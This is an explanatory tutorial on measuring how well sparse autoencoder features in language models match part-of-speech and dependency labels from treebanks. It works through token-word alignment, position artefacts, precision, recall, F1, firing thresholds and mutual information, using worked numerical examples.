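# Measuring agreement between sparse dictionary features and treebank annotations

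## What is being compared when dictionary features are scored against a treebank?

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a small neural network trained on the internal activations of a language model. It rewrites each activation, a long list of numbers with no obvious meaning, as a short list of active entries from a large learned dictionary. These entries are usually called features, though many papers call them "latents". A treebank is a corpus in which people have labelled every word with its part of speech and its grammatical relation to another word. To score dictionary features against a treebank, a researcher runs the annotated sentences through the model, records which words each feature fires on, and measures how closely they match the words with a given label, such as noun or subject.

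The SAE learns its features without grammatical labels, and the treebank's annotators never saw the model, so agreement between the two is some evidence that the model's activations contain a category like the linguists' own. Many claims about what a feature means rest on weaker evidence, namely a researcher's reading of the texts on which the feature fires most strongly. *Parts-of-Speech as Emergent Categories in SAE Latent Space* (Bondielli, Passaro and colleagues, 2026) argues that such claims need checking against an established inventory of categories, not just top examples. A treebank allows that check on every word, including those where a supposed noun feature should have fired but did not.

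### From an activation to a list of features

A language model works on tokens, which may be whole words, pieces of words or punctuation marks. It holds a vector for each token, and each layer adds to that vector. The running total is the residual stream, which *Finding Neurons in a Haystack* (Gurnee, Nanda and colleagues, 2023) defines as the sum of the outputs of all previous layers. Attention layers move information between token positions, while multi-layer perceptrons, the other main kind of layer, work on each position separately. The vector at *dog* in "The dog was chased" can therefore hold information that attention layers have carried over from *The*, as well as the identity of the word *dog*. In Llama-3-8B, the model that Bondielli and colleagues study, this vector has 4,096 coordinates.

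Interpreting a single coordinate of the residual stream is unlikely to help. Gurnee and colleagues explain that the residual stream has no privileged basis. One could rotate the whole space and expect the model to function the same, so there is no reason for a property of the text to line up with one coordinate. There may also be more properties than coordinates. A model can still store them by giving each property its own direction and keeping the directions nearly perpendicular, which researchers call superposition. The properties then interfere with one another, but the interference stays low as long as few of them are present at once.

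An SAE is an attempt to recover those directions. Chanin, Dulka and Garriga-Alonso (2025), in *Feature Hedging*, give the standard form. An encoder turns the activation $a$ into a vector of feature activations $f$, and a decoder turns $f$ back into an approximation $\hat{a}$ of the original:

$$f = \sigma\left(W_{\text{enc}}(a - b_{\text{dec}}) + b_{\text{enc}}\right)$$

$$\hat{a} = W_{\text{dec}} f + b_{\text{dec}}$$

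Each row of $W_{\text{enc}}$ is a direction in activation space, and multiplying the activation by it measures how far the activation extends in that direction. Each column of $W_{\text{dec}}$ is the direction that one feature contributes to the reconstruction. The $b$ terms are learned offsets. Some versions, including the one in *Interpretable Embeddings with Sparse Autoencoders* (2025), do not subtract $b_{\text{dec}}$, but the scoring works the same either way. The function $\sigma$ switches features off. ReLU sets negative values to zero and leaves positive values unchanged. TopK keeps only the $k$ largest values and sets the rest to zero.

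Training adjusts the weights to minimise

$$\mathcal{L} = \|a - \hat{a}\|_2^2 + \lambda \mathcal{S} + \alpha \mathcal{L}_{\text{aux}}$$

The first term is the reconstruction loss, the squared distance between the activation and its approximation. The second term penalises codes with too much activity. In the ordinary ReLU version, $\mathcal{S}$ is the sum of the feature activations, and $\lambda$ sets its weight. A TopK SAE doesn't need this penalty because $k$ caps the number of active features. The third term, which some versions omit, discourages features that never fire.

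A small example shows how the choice of $\sigma$ affects the scoring. Let the activation have two coordinates and the dictionary four features, pointing right, up, left and down, with all offsets at zero. For the activation (2, 1), the encoder computes 2, 1, −2 and −1. ReLU leaves 2, 1, 0, 0, and the decoder rebuilds (2, 1) exactly; with $\lambda = 0.1$ the loss is 0.3, all of it from the sparsity penalty. TopK with $k = 1$ leaves 2, 0, 0, 0, and the decoder returns (2, 0), with a squared error of 1. The "up" feature is therefore active in the ReLU SAE but not in the TopK SAE. If "up" were the feature for nouns and this word were a noun, the TopK SAE would be scored as missing it only because another feature had a larger value.

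Real dictionaries are much larger. The SAE that Bondielli and colleagues use has 131,072 features, 32 for every coordinate of the activation, and 130,246 of them fired at least once on their treebank. Very few fire on any one token. In the SAEs that Chanin and colleagues trained to compare sparsity levels, the average number of features active per token ranged from about 5 to about 200.

We might expect one of these features to stand for one property if an activation is a sum of a few directions, one for each property that the token has in its context. In that case, a code with one entry per property rebuilds the activation well and uses few entries, which the loss rewards. Some examples from grammar are encouraging. The project page of *Language Models Share Representations of Latent Grammatical Concepts Across Typologically Diverse Languages* reports SAE features for grammatical number,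 gender and tense in Llama-3 and Aya-23, a multilingual model, often with the same feature serving several languages. However, its judgement that these features each have a single clear meaning comes from qualitative analysis, and a treebank can be used to quantify that kind of judgement.

The loss contains no term for grammar or meaning, and Chanin and colleagues describe two ways in which minimising it can make features correspond less well to linguistic categories. In absorption, a general feature fails to fire where a more specific one does. For example, a feature for cities in the USA may not fire on *New York* or *Detroit*, because each has its own feature. In hedging, an SAE with too few features mixes correlated properties into one feature. They expect both problems to affect parts of speech especially badly, since nearly every other property of a word sits below its part of speech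 in a hierarchy. Low agreement with a treebank therefore does not prove that the model lacks the category, because the dictionary may have failed to isolate it.

### What a treebank records

Universal Dependencies (UD) is an open community project that maintains treebanks for nearly 200 languages under one annotation scheme. It has 17 part-of-speech tags, which cover the familiar classes (NOUN, VERB, ADJ for adjectives, PRON for pronouns) and some finer ones, such as PROPN for proper nouns, AUX for auxiliary verbs and ADP for adpositions, which in English mostly means prepositions. Each word also has a head, the word on which it depends, and a dependency label that names the relation between the two. The project's own introduction uses this sentence:

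| No. | Word | Tag | Head | Dependency label |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | The | DET | dog | det |
| 2 | dog | NOUN | chased | nsubj:pass |
| 3 | was | AUX | chased | aux:pass |
| 4 | chased | VERB | none | root |
| 5 | by | ADP | cat | case |
| 6 | the | DET | cat | det |
| 7 | cat | NOUN | chased | obl |
| 8 | . | PUNCT | chased | punct |

The main verb, *chased*, is the root and has no head. *Dog* is its subject, and the label has a subtype after the colon because the clause is passive. *Cat* is an oblique, a noun that depends on the verb without being its subject or object. The preposition *by* depends on *cat*, rather than the reverse, because UD generally links content words directly to each other. In an active clause, the subject label has no passive subtype. *Introduction to Dependency Grammar and Treebanks*, a set of lecture slides from ÚFAL at Charles University in Prague, gives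 the example "They buy and sell books", in which *They* is the nsubj and *books* the obj of *buy*.

Anyone scoring a feature has to decide how to treat subtypes. Suppose a feature fires on grammatical subjects of every kind, including *dog* above. That firing is a false positive if only the bare label nsubj counts, but a hit if the subtype after the colon is stripped first.

The way the labels were produced can also affect the score. Bondielli and colleagues use GUM, a corpus of English texts from a dozen genres that students at Georgetown University annotate as part of a course. According to Universal Dependencies' *UD English GUM*, the annotators assigned part-of-speech tags by hand in another scheme, and a program converted these to UD tags. The dependency labels were annotated by hand directly in UD. Converting the tags can change how words are classified. Universal Dependencies' *UD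 for English* notes that a word with the relation advmod, an adverbial modifier, must generally have the tag ADV, so UD treats as adverbs some words that the older English tagset classifies differently. A feature that followed the older classification would lose points on those words.

That older tagset is the Penn Treebank's, and Chanin and colleagues use it directly for their part-of-speech dataset. They keep seven tags, including DT for determiners, NNS for plural nouns, and IN for both prepositions and subordinating conjunctions. UD has separate tags for these last two, ADP and SCONJ. A feature that fired on *of*, *in* and *because* would therefore match IN more closely than ADP. Scores from the two schemes are not interchangeable, even where both papers report results for parts of speech.

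### Pairing tokens with words

Features fire on the model's tokens, while labels apply to the treebank's words, and the two often have different boundaries. Tokens therefore have to be matched to words before anything can be counted.

Bondielli and colleagues do this through character positions. They note where each treebank word starts and ends in the sentence, and do the same for each token. A token that runs from character $s$ up to but not including $e$ overlaps a word that runs from $t_{\text{start}}$ up to $t_{\text{end}}$ if

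$$s < t_{\text{end}} \quad \text{and} \quad e > t_{\text{start}}$$

Gurnee and colleagues mention that the name *Eiffel Tower* becomes the four tokens *E*, *iff*, *el* and *Tower*. If we number the characters of "the Eiffel Tower" from 0 and include the space before a word in its first token, the word *Eiffel* runs from 4 to 10. The tokens *E* (3 to 5), *iff* (5 to 8) and *el* (8 to 10) all pass the test. The token *Tower* fails because it starts at 10, which is not less than the end of *Eiffel*, even though its leading space comes directly after that word.

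Three tokens now compete to represent one word. Bondielli and colleagues take the leftmost and read the word's features off that token alone. Chanin and colleagues take the last. A third possibility is to copy the word's label to every one of its subwords and count each as a separate case. Gurnee and colleagues, who probe individual neurons and not SAE features, may have done this, but their description does not settle it: they write of "a token alignment and character mapping" that adapts the labels to the model's tokens, without specifying what continuation pieces receive. (They also name the Penn Treebank as their source in the text and the English Web Treebank in a table. Their tags and dependency labels are those of UD, which fits the second.)

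Suppose two invented features are scored against PROPN, the tag of both *Eiffel* and *Tower*. Feature A fires once a name is complete, on *el* (the end of *Eiffel*) and on *Tower*. Feature B fires on capitalised tokens, here *E* (the start of *Eiffel*) and *Tower*. Neither fires on *the*.

| Rule | Cases labelled PROPN | Feature A | Feature B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leftmost subword | 2 | 1 hit, 1 miss | 2 hits, 0 misses |
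| Last subword | 2 | 2 hits, 0 misses | 1 hit, 1 miss |
| Label on every subword | 4 | 2 hits, 2 misses | 2 hits, 2 misses |

The leftmost rule makes the capital-letter feature look like the better detector of proper nouns. The last-subword rule reverses the order, and copying the label produces a tie. Recall, the share of labelled words on which a feature fires, varies between one half and one for the same feature on the same text, depending on the rule.

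Under the leftmost rule, a feature that fires only on the continuation pieces of long words registers neither hits nor false alarms. Copying counts a word once for each of its pieces. In the phrase above, PROPN accounts for two of three cases if each word counts once, and four of five if each token does. Rare names and foreign words tend to break into more pieces than *the* or *and*, so across a whole corpus copying will raise the weight of some tags relative to others, and of the less common words within each tag.

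Another option is to combine the activations of a word's pieces. Gurnee and colleagues suggest taking their mean or maximum over a span when a property belongs to several tokens together. Bondielli and colleagues considered averaging but rejected it because continuation pieces may dilute the activations that carry the category. This concern applies more to how strongly a feature fires than to whether it fires. Feature activations are never negative, so the average is above zero whenever the feature fires on any piece. With a threshold of zero, averaging would therefore give both A and B full credit on *Eiffel*, as it would any feature that fires on at least one of the word's pieces.

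Bondielli and colleagues represent a word by its leftmost token, arguing that this is where the model can first identify the word. This is right for a word that forms one token but doubtful for a split word. A model of this kind processes text from left to right, so the activation at *E* cannot depend on *iff* or *el*, which come later. It can reflect only the earlier context and a capital letter, and an *E* after *the* is compatible with a proper noun, an adjective or a common noun. Gurnee and colleagues raise a similar point about neurons that may respond to *Eiffel Tower* only after the pieces *E* and *iff*. They also cite earlier work on factual recall which suggests that neurons matter most at the last token of a multi-token subject. A miss at the leftmost subword may therefore mean only that the model had not yet processed enough of the word.

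The last subword avoids this difficulty, though it has no access to later words either. At *dog* in the example sentence, nothing yet marks the clause as passive, which is a reason to expect trouble with dependency labels determined by later words. In the dataset of Chanin and colleagues, the choice of subword probably matters little for most tags, because apart from plural nouns they cover mainly short function words and the possessive ending, which tokenisers seldom split. For plural nouns, the last subword is a natural choice because it usually contains the plural ending. The choice would matter far more in a study of proper nouns or verbs. Reporting a separate score for single-token words would avoid the choice, but would exclude many of the rarer words.

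Alignment problems can also arise when the treebank splits text that the model's tokeniser keeps together. Universal Dependencies treats *don't* as two words, *do* and *n't*, and *cannot* as *can* and *not*, and splits *search-engine* into three, counting the hyphen. If a tokeniser keeps *cannot* whole, the single token overlaps both words, so a feature for auxiliaries that fires on it scores a true positive for *can* and a false positive for *not*, which UD tags as a particle. If the tokeniser splits *don't* into *don* and *'t*, the piece *don* overlaps both *do* and the first letter of *n't*. The leftmost rule then assigns *don* to both words and drops *'t* from the data, while the last-subword rule assigns *don* to *do* and *'t* to *n't*.

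Such forms are too rare to dominate a score. Universal Dependencies lists 4,455 of them in GUM, with an average of two words each, so they supply about 3.5 per cent of the corpus's 256,739 words. But they are concentrated in a few tags, mainly auxiliaries, pronouns and particles, and the problem affects nearly every instance of the particle *n't*.

### Features that fire because a token comes first

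Even with a perfect pairing, a feature that tracks position can be credited with a grammatical category. *Dense SAE Latents Are Features, Not Bugs* (2025), a study of features that fire on a large share of tokens, finds some that encode position in the text and others that track parts of speech. Parts of speech are not spread evenly over positions. For example, English sentences open with a pronoun or a determiner much more often than with a particle. A position feature will therefore agree somewhat with certain tags even if it is not sensitive to grammar.

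Position and category coincide completely in a small set of controlled sentences that Bondielli and colleagues used alongside GUM. They built the sentences from templates such as "I see the dog", "There is a dog" and "I walk" to check whether the features they had selected for each tag would fire in simple, predictable contexts. Every template opens with *I* or *There*, which UD tags as PRON, and has no other pronoun. A feature that fires only on the first word of each sentence, whatever that word is, would therefore fire on every pronoun and nothing else. Its precision (the share of its firings that fall on the label) and its recall would both be 1.

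They tested for it by prepending "1." to all the templates, so that "I saw the cute cat" became "1. I saw the cute cat", and recomputing the activations. Features that had fired on *I* now fired on *1*, which is a numeral. In the imaginary set of 100 sentences, the perfect pronoun feature would now score zero on pronouns and look like a perfect numeral feature. According to the text of the paper, all the features that had fired on the pronoun moved, but the figure caption says only that several did. If the text is right, none of the features active on *I* in the template they show was firing because *I* is a pronoun.

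The artefact does less damage in a natural corpus, and how much less depends on how the text is fed into the model. Bondielli and colleagues feed in one sentence at a time, so every sentence has its own first token. GUM has 14,353 sentences and 252,284 tokens by the treebank's own count, so about 5.7 per cent of tokens come first in the input. Gurnee and colleagues join the sentences of a document and then use sequences of up to 512 tokens. Their 1,438 sequences contain 281,044 tokens, of which only about 0.5 per cent can come first. Relative to the size of the data, a first-token feature would therefore fire about ten times as often with single sentences as with these longer sequences. Bondielli and colleagues do not estimate how much the artefact affects their results on GUM. They also do not say whether their sentences were preceded by a begin-of-text marker, which many pipelines add.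 If they were, at least part of the effect would probably fall on the marker instead of a word.

The simplest remedy is to exclude the first token of every input from the count. If each input is a single sentence, this would discard 14,353 words of GUM, including many pronouns and conjunctions. Adding a fixed prefix such as "1." to each input keeps those words in the data, as long as the prefix is not scored.

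## How well does one feature match one label?

Pairing tokens with words gives every word a label and a list of the features that fire on it. Any one feature and any one label then sort the words into four groups:

| | Word has the label | Word lacks the label |
|---|---|---|
| Feature fires | true positive (TP) | false positive (FP) |
| Feature does not fire | false negative (FN) | true negative (TN) |

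In these terms, precision ($P$) divides the true positives by all firings, and recall ($R$) divides them by all labelled words. F1 is the harmonic mean of the two. Gurnee and colleagues score their probes with the same three formulas:

$$P = \frac{TP}{TP+FP} \qquad R = \frac{TP}{TP+FN} \qquad F_1 = \frac{2PR}{P+R} = \frac{2\,TP}{2\,TP+FP+FN}$$

Suppose a text has 10,000 words, of which 1,700 are nouns. That share is close to the one in the GUM data used by Bondielli and colleagues, where 29,289 of 177,410 words are nouns. Feature A fires on 900 words of the text and feature B on 4,000.

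| | Feature A | Feature B |
|---|---|---|
| Nouns on which it fires (TP) | 810 | 1,615 |
| Other words on which it fires (FP) | 90 | 2,385 |
| Nouns on which it does not fire (FN) | 890 | 85 |
| Other words on which it does not fire (TN) | 8,210 | 5,915 |
| Precision | 0.90 | 0.40 |
| Recall | 0.48 | 0.95 |
| F1 | 0.62 | 0.57 |

When A fires, the word is very probably a noun, but A misses more than half of the nouns. B fires on nearly every noun, but more than half of the words it fires on are not nouns. Someone who saw only the two F1 scores could not tell that the features make opposite kinds of error.

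The harmonic mean stays close to the lower of the two numbers, which is useful because high recall alone is easy to get. For nouns, a feature that fires on every word has a recall of 1 and a precision of 0.17. The ordinary average is 0.585, but F1 is only 0.29. The feature gets this score without any sensitivity to grammar, and it would score 0.02 on a label that only one word in a hundred carries. An F1 of 0.3 is therefore unremarkable for nouns but well above the baseline for a rare tag.

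Unlike accuracy, F1 does not count true negatives. Counting them gives odd results here, since a feature that never fires is correct on 83 per cent of the words in this text, while B is correct on only 75 per cent. Gurnee and colleagues prefer F1 because they care more about the words that carry the label than those that lack it. They also computed Matthews correlation, which uses all four cells, and found largely the same results. A scores 0.61 and B scores 0.51 on this measure, the same order as under F1 but with a wider gap.

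F1 gives precision and recall equal weight, and a researcher can change that with a parameter $\beta$:

$$F_\beta = \frac{(1+\beta^2)PR}{\beta^2 P + R}$$

With $\beta = 0.5$, which favours precision, A scores 0.76 and B 0.46, but with $\beta = 2$, which favours recall, A scores 0.53 and B 0.75. B also scores very slightly higher on mutual information, which includes what one learns when a feature does not fire. In *Evaluating the Interpretability of Sparse Autoencoders with Concept Annotations*, Klotz, Dantas and colleagues (2026) match SAE features to attributes that people have marked in images. They recommend a $\beta$ of at most 1 for choosing features that will work in a group, because another feature in the group can supply the missing recall. That reason does not apply when testing whether a single feature stands for nouns.

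### Finding the best match for a label

To find the best match, a researcher fills in the table for every feature in the dictionary and keeps the feature with the highest F1. Klotz and colleagues write this as

$$l_a^* = \arg\max_{l} F_1\left(\mathbf{y}_a, \mathbf{z}^{l}_{\text{bin}}\right)$$

where $\mathbf{y}_a$ records which samples carry attribute $a$ and $\mathbf{z}^{l}_{\text{bin}}$ records the samples on which feature $l$ fires. With 17 tags and the roughly 130,000 features active on GUM, there are about 2.2 million tables. Each is cheap, because the whole table follows from the length of the text, the number of labelled words, the number of firings, and the number of firings that fall on the label.

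Karvonen, Wright and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring Progress in Dictionary Learning for Language Model Interpretability*, used the same method on small language models trained on transcripts of chess and Othello games. Board games are convenient because the rules determine every label exactly. For each property of the board, such as a knight on f3, they took the highest F1 that any feature reached, and they called the average of these values coverage. The best chess dictionaries reached a coverage of only 0.48, according to *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026). A second task, board reconstruction, predicts a property whenever any feature with a precision of at least 0.95 for that property fires. The best score on this task was 0.85. *From States to Dynamics* (2026) points out that people easily confuse the two measures, although only coverage gives each property a single feature.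 We would expect the gap between the scores if many of the features resemble A, since one of them can fire where another does not.

The search can pick the same feature for several labels. *A Geometric View for Understanding Concept Learning and Neuron Interpretation* (2026) calls a concept "detected" if the chosen units fire on all of it, and "separated" if they also fire on nothing else. In the table's terms, detection requires FN to be zero, and separation requires FP to be zero as well. A feature that fires on every word detects all 17 tags but separates none of them. B comes close to detecting nouns but is far from separating them.

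Some researchers discard part of the dictionary before the search. *The SuperActivator Mechanism* (2025), a study of how models signal concepts in images and text, left out SAE units that activated on nearly all samples or on none. A stricter filter could remove the feature that best matches the label. In *Sparse Autoencoders Can Capture Language-Specific Concepts Across Diverse Languages* (2025), Andrylie, Rahmanisa and colleagues call features that fire on more than 10 per cent of tokens "high frequency latents", and note that earlier work found some of them less interpretable. They keep these features because the ones they are looking for fire this often. Anyone looking for nouns should keep them too, since a perfect noun feature would fire on 17 per cent of the words in our text. If a researcher excluded everything above 10 per cent, the best remaining feature could fire on at most 1,000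 of the 1,700 nouns, for a recall of 0.59 and an F1 of 0.74.

The highest F1 in a large search is also partly due to luck. Suppose five features would all score 0.60 on an unlimited supply of text, but score 0.55, 0.58, 0.60, 0.62 and 0.65 on the sample at hand. The search returns the feature that scored 0.65, although we should expect it to score only 0.60 on new text. With a hundred thousand candidates, the overestimate may be larger, and some features may match a rare label by chance alone. Choosing the feature on one part of the treebank and computing its score on another avoids this overestimate. Each document should go entirely to one part, because a name that recurs throughout a document would otherwise appear in both.

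This bias is likely to be larger for rare labels, because each score is computed from fewer words. If a feature's true recall is one half and we treat the words as independent, the standard error of the measured recall is about 0.003 on the 29,289 nouns in GUM but 0.03 on the 281 symbols in the same data. Results from Bondielli and colleagues fit this pattern, although they concern groups of features rather than single features. For each tag, they chose a group so that at least 95 per cent of the tag's training words activated one or more of its features. On the test split, 94.9 per cent of nouns did so, but only 88.9 per cent of symbols and 72.7 per cent of words tagged X, a tag for words that fit no other class. Symbols and X are the two rarest tags. Luck in the selection probably does not fully explain the result for X, because a miscellaneous class may contain quite different words in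 different documents.

Karvonen and colleagues also separate selection from scoring in their reconstruction task, identifying high-precision features on 1,000 games and making predictions on another 1,000. As printed, however, their formula uses the firing threshold that works best on each test board, which reintroduces some of the bias.

In *SynthSAEBench*, Chanin and Garriga-Alonso (2026) construct artificial activations from 16,384 known directions, train SAEs on them, and match each SAE feature to the true direction that its decoder column most resembles. They compute the precision, recall and F1 of the feature's firings only after matching, so the score doesn't affect which match is chosen. A treebank supplies labels but no directions, so a researcher using this method would first have to estimate a direction for each label.

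### Narrow, broad and mixed features

Precision and recall can also help show whether a feature is more specific or more general than a label. Gurnee and colleagues take high precision with low recall as a sign that a neuron represents something more specific than the label, such as French nouns when the label is French text. Low precision with high recall suggests that the neuron represents either something more general or a mixture of unrelated things.

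Suppose that 850 of the 1,700 nouns in our text are plural, and that all 810 nouns on which A fires are among them. Scored against plural nouns, A still has a precision of 0.90, but its recall rises to 0.95 and its F1 to 0.93. A would then be a very good detector of plural nouns, though only a mediocre detector of nouns in general. UD treebanks mark grammatical number, so a researcher can check this directly. If no finer label raises the recall, A's misses may be due to absorption by features for particular words, and they should then cluster on those words.

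Gurnee and colleagues found an example of each pattern in Pythia 6.9B, an open language model from EleutherAI. Both examples are individual neurons in the model's multi-layer perceptrons, not SAE features, and the researchers found them by training probes that could use only one neuron each. When they probed for passive verbs, they found L8.N8915 (neuron 8915 in layer 8), which had high recall and low precision. It fires on all the passive verbs, but also on adjacent adpositions and on past participles in adnominal clauses (clauses that modify a noun), such as *chased* in "the dog chased by the cat". When they probed for verbs in general, they found L9.N7566, which had high precision and low recall. It fires on most verbs, especially infinitives, but not on passives, adjectival modifiers, plural root verbs, or past participles in certain dependency roles.

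The two sets of words don't look arbitrary, although neither is a UD category. The participle in "the dog chased by the cat" is passive in meaning, and *by* often follows a passive verb. Some of the first neuron's false positives may therefore reflect where the annotators drew the label's boundary. Gurnee and colleagues conclude that we should not assume a model divides language into categories that are familiar or convenient to people.

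The precision of L8.N8915 also depends on which words count as negatives. For labels that apply only to verbs, such as tense, Gurnee and colleagues drew the negative examples only from other verbs. If they did the same for the passive label, the neuron's firings on *by* could not have lowered its precision, and the researchers would have found them only by examining its activations more widely. In a score computed over every word of a treebank, each of those firings would be a false positive.

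Low precision does not necessarily indicate breadth. Gurnee and colleagues point out that a neuron that responds to several unrelated things would produce the same numbers. All the neurons they found for compound words, such as "prime factors", had higher recall than precision, and these neurons were clearly mixed. One of them, in the smallest Pythia model, also fires on "International Coven" and many other varied fragments. SAEs are supposed to separate such mixtures, but hedging can still combine correlated properties in one feature, so the same problem applies to B.

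Precision and recall don't show which words produced B's 2,385 false positives, so they can't tell us whether B responds to one kind of word or a mixture. A natural first step is to break down the false positives by tag and dependency label. If 2,000 of them were determiners, adjectives and proper nouns, B would probably be a feature for words in noun phrases. If they were adverbs, punctuation marks and verbs with no common function or position, B would more likely be a mixture.

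Other checks need no grammatical labels. Gurnee and colleagues averaged a neuron's activation over every occurrence of each token in the vocabulary. The averages showed that several neurons that had seemed to respond to the names of particular kinds of athlete responded to anything connected with one sport, while the supposed ice hockey neuron seemed to respond to Canada. They also suggest clustering the texts that strongly activate a neuron. The clusters for a neuron that responds to knives, forks and spoons would share a meaning, unlike those for a neuron that responds to dice and poetry. They admit that what counts as a shared meaning is subjective.

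The next tokens a neuron makes more likely can also help identify its function. One can estimate this direct effect by multiplying the neuron's output weights by the unembedding matrix, which turns the model's final activations into next-token scores. For neurons that fire on punctuation at the end of a sentence, Gurnee and colleagues found that most capitalised tokens became more likely and most lower-case ones less likely, which is consistent with a single function. Andrylie and colleagues apply a similar analysis to SAE features. For B, related promoted tokens would suggest one broad property, while unrelated ones would suggest a mixture. This method measures only the direct effect, not what later layers do with the feature.

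Reading only the strongest activations is a poor substitute for these checks. In a search of 10 billion tokens, 16 of the top 20 examples for the "prime factors" neuron came from German words beginning with "Schönhe". High scores can also mislead. Another neuron had an F1 above 0.95 for the titles of scientific papers, but these titles accounted for less than half of its activations. The rest were section titles, which were too rare in the random sample of non-title tokens to affect the score. In this case, inspection showed that the neuron responded to a broad category of titles rather than to unrelated kinds of text.

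A feature may also match a label only because it tracks something that usually accompanies the label. To test this, Klotz and colleagues made pairs of images that differ in a single attribute, such as a bird whose belly changes from solid to striped, and checked whether the matched features switched on or off accordingly. Larger dictionaries produced better matches, but their matched features tended to respond less well to these changes, which is a reason not to treat a high F1 as proof that a feature tracks the label itself. The nearest equivalent for parts of speech is to test a noun feature on a word such as *drink*, where it should fire in "the drink" but not in "to drink". This test is less controlled because the preceding word also changes.

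### The firing threshold

All these counts depend on the definition of firing. A feature usually counts as firing when its activation is above zero, and Bondielli, Klotz, Andrylie, and Chanin and Garriga-Alonso all use this rule. It treats a barely active feature the same as one at full strength.

The effect of a cut at zero depends on the SAE. A JumpReLU SAE learns a minimum value for each feature and sets anything lower to zero, so a cut at zero already excludes weak activations. The number of features that can be active at once in an SAE, such as the $k$ of a TopK SAE, has an effect similar to a threshold, and Chanin and Garriga-Alonso report that this number controls a trade-off between precision and recall.

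Karvonen and colleagues use an adjustable cut, expressed as a fraction $t$ of the feature's maximum activation on the dataset:

$$\phi_{f_i,t}(\mathbf{x}) = \mathbb{1}\left[f_i(\mathbf{x}) > t \cdot f_i^{\max}\right]$$

The expression equals 1 when the feature counts as firing and 0 otherwise. Expressing the cut as a fraction allows the same setting to serve features with very different scales, although a single outlier can raise the maximum and with it the cut. The following invented example has 100 words, 20 of them nouns:

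| Cut $t$ | Words on which the feature fires | Of these, nouns | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 30 | 18 | 0.60 | 0.90 | 0.72 |
| 0.1 | 22 | 17 | 0.77 | 0.85 | 0.81 |
| 0.2 | 18 | 15 | 0.83 | 0.75 | 0.79 |
| 0.5 | 10 | 9 | 0.90 | 0.45 | 0.60 |
| 0.8 | 3 | 3 | 1.00 | 0.15 | 0.26 |

Raising the threshold from 0 to 0.1 removes seven false positives and misses only one more noun, so F1 improves. Above 0.1, the loss in recall outweighs the gain in precision. In the table, the feature's apparent granularity also depends on the threshold. At 0 it looks somewhat broad. At 0.5 its precision and recall are almost the same as A's, and someone might mistake it for a feature of some subclass of nouns.

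Raising the cut never increases recall and does not always increase precision. If the three strongest activations had fallen on proper nouns, which have a separate tag, precision at a cut of 0.8 would have been zero. A feature's strongest activations may represent a different category from its moderate ones, and researchers disagree about how to score such a feature. Suppose a feature fires at strength 8 on all 20 nouns and at strength 2 on 10 adjectives. Its F1 is 0.80 with a cut at zero and 1 with a cut at half the maximum. Karvonen and colleagues sweep the threshold, which gives the feature full credit. Klotz and colleagues deliberately withhold that credit because they regard a feature that encodes different concepts at different strengths as insufficiently disentangled.

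The choice of cut may matter less in practice than these examples suggest. Karvonen and colleagues tried ten cuts from 0 to 0.9, and the best was typically 0, 0.1 or 0.2. *The SuperActivator Mechanism* compared cuts that keep different shares of the strongest activations, and found that SAE units detected concepts about equally well across them. It suggests that the sparsity penalty may reduce the contrast between strong and moderate activations. Both results make zero a reasonable default, though neither concerns parts of speech. Researchers who tune the cut should use the same split they use to select the feature, since trying ten cuts for each feature makes the search ten times as large.

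## What does mutual information show that precision and recall do not?

Mutual information measures how much knowing whether a feature fired reduces our uncertainty about a word's label. Unlike precision and recall, it uses all four groups in the table, including the true negatives.

The usual measure of uncertainty is entropy. If $p(y)$ is the share of words with label value $y$, the entropy of the label in bits is

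$$H(Y) = -\sum_y p(y)\log_2 p(y)$$

A label's entropy is 1 bit when half the words have it and 0 when every word has it, because there is then no uncertainty about which words have it. In our text of 10,000 words, 17 per cent are nouns, so the entropy of the noun label is $-0.17\log_2 0.17 - 0.83\log_2 0.83 = 0.658$ bits.

Mutual information subtracts the entropy that remains, on average, once we know the state $X$ of the feature:

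$$I(X;Y) = H(Y) - H(Y \mid X)$$

| | Feature A | Feature B |
|---|---|---|
| Share of words on which it fires | 0.09 | 0.40 |
| Share of nouns where it fires | 0.900 | 0.404 |
| Entropy where it fires | 0.469 | 0.973 |
| Share of nouns where it does not fire | 0.098 | 0.014 |
| Entropy where it does not fire | 0.462 | 0.107 |
| Average remaining entropy | 0.463 | 0.454 |
| Mutual information | 0.195 | 0.204 |

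Mutual information puts B slightly ahead, whereas F1 put A ahead.

### Credit for words on which a feature does not fire

When B fires, we are less sure whether the word is a noun than we were before, since a 40 per cent chance is closer to 50 per cent than a 17 per cent chance is. B makes up for this when it does not fire, because only 85 of those 6,000 words, which make up 60 per cent of the text, are nouns. A does not fire on 9,100 words, but nearly one in ten of them is a noun.

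An equivalent formula lets us divide the total between the two cases:

$$I(X;Y) = \sum_{x,y} p(x,y)\log_2\frac{p(x,y)}{p(x)\,p(y)}$$

| Contribution in bits | Feature A | Feature B |
|---|---|---|
| Words on which the feature fires | 0.167 | 0.088 |
| Words on which it does not fire | 0.028 | 0.116 |

Most of A's information comes from the words on which it fires, while more than half of B's comes from the words on which it does not. This is why A has the higher F1. F1 is closer to what we want for judging whether a feature stands for nouns, but mutual information better measures how much someone could learn about the label from the feature.

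Mutual information also does not show the direction of the relationship. A feature that fires on all 8,300 other words and on no nouns has a mutual information of 0.658 bits, the same as a perfect noun feature, although its F1 for nouns is zero. Few SAE features fire that often, but the problem also affects sparser ones. Suppose 1,000 of the words are determiners and a feature fires on exactly those. It provides 0.028 bits about nouns, because a determiner is never a noun. Feature C, which fires on 100 nouns and nothing else, provides only 0.026 bits, so a ranking by mutual information would put it below the determiner feature despite its perfect precision. A feature is a sign of a noun only if its precision exceeds the overall share of nouns, which is 0.17 here.

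### Which entropy to divide by

Mutual information can't exceed the entropy of either the label or the feature, so researchers often divide by one of these entropies to get a score between 0 and 1. The choice of divisor greatly affects the score. In the table below, feature D fires once in the whole text, on a noun.

| | Mutual information (bits) | Divided by label's entropy | Divided by feature's entropy |
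|---|---|---|---|
| Feature A | 0.195 | 0.30 | 0.45 |
| Feature B | 0.204 | 0.31 | 0.21 |
| Feature C | 0.026 | 0.04 | 0.32 |
| Feature D | 0.0003 | 0.0004 | 0.17 |

Dividing mutual information by the label's entropy gives the share of the uncertainty about whether a token is a noun that the feature removes. This gives higher scores to features that cover much of the label, but it doesn't change how features rank for any one label, because the denominator is the same for all of them. Dividing by the feature's entropy gives higher scores to features that fire rarely and precisely. D scores nearly as high as B on this measure, although a feature that fires on a single random token has a 17 per cent chance of firing on a noun.

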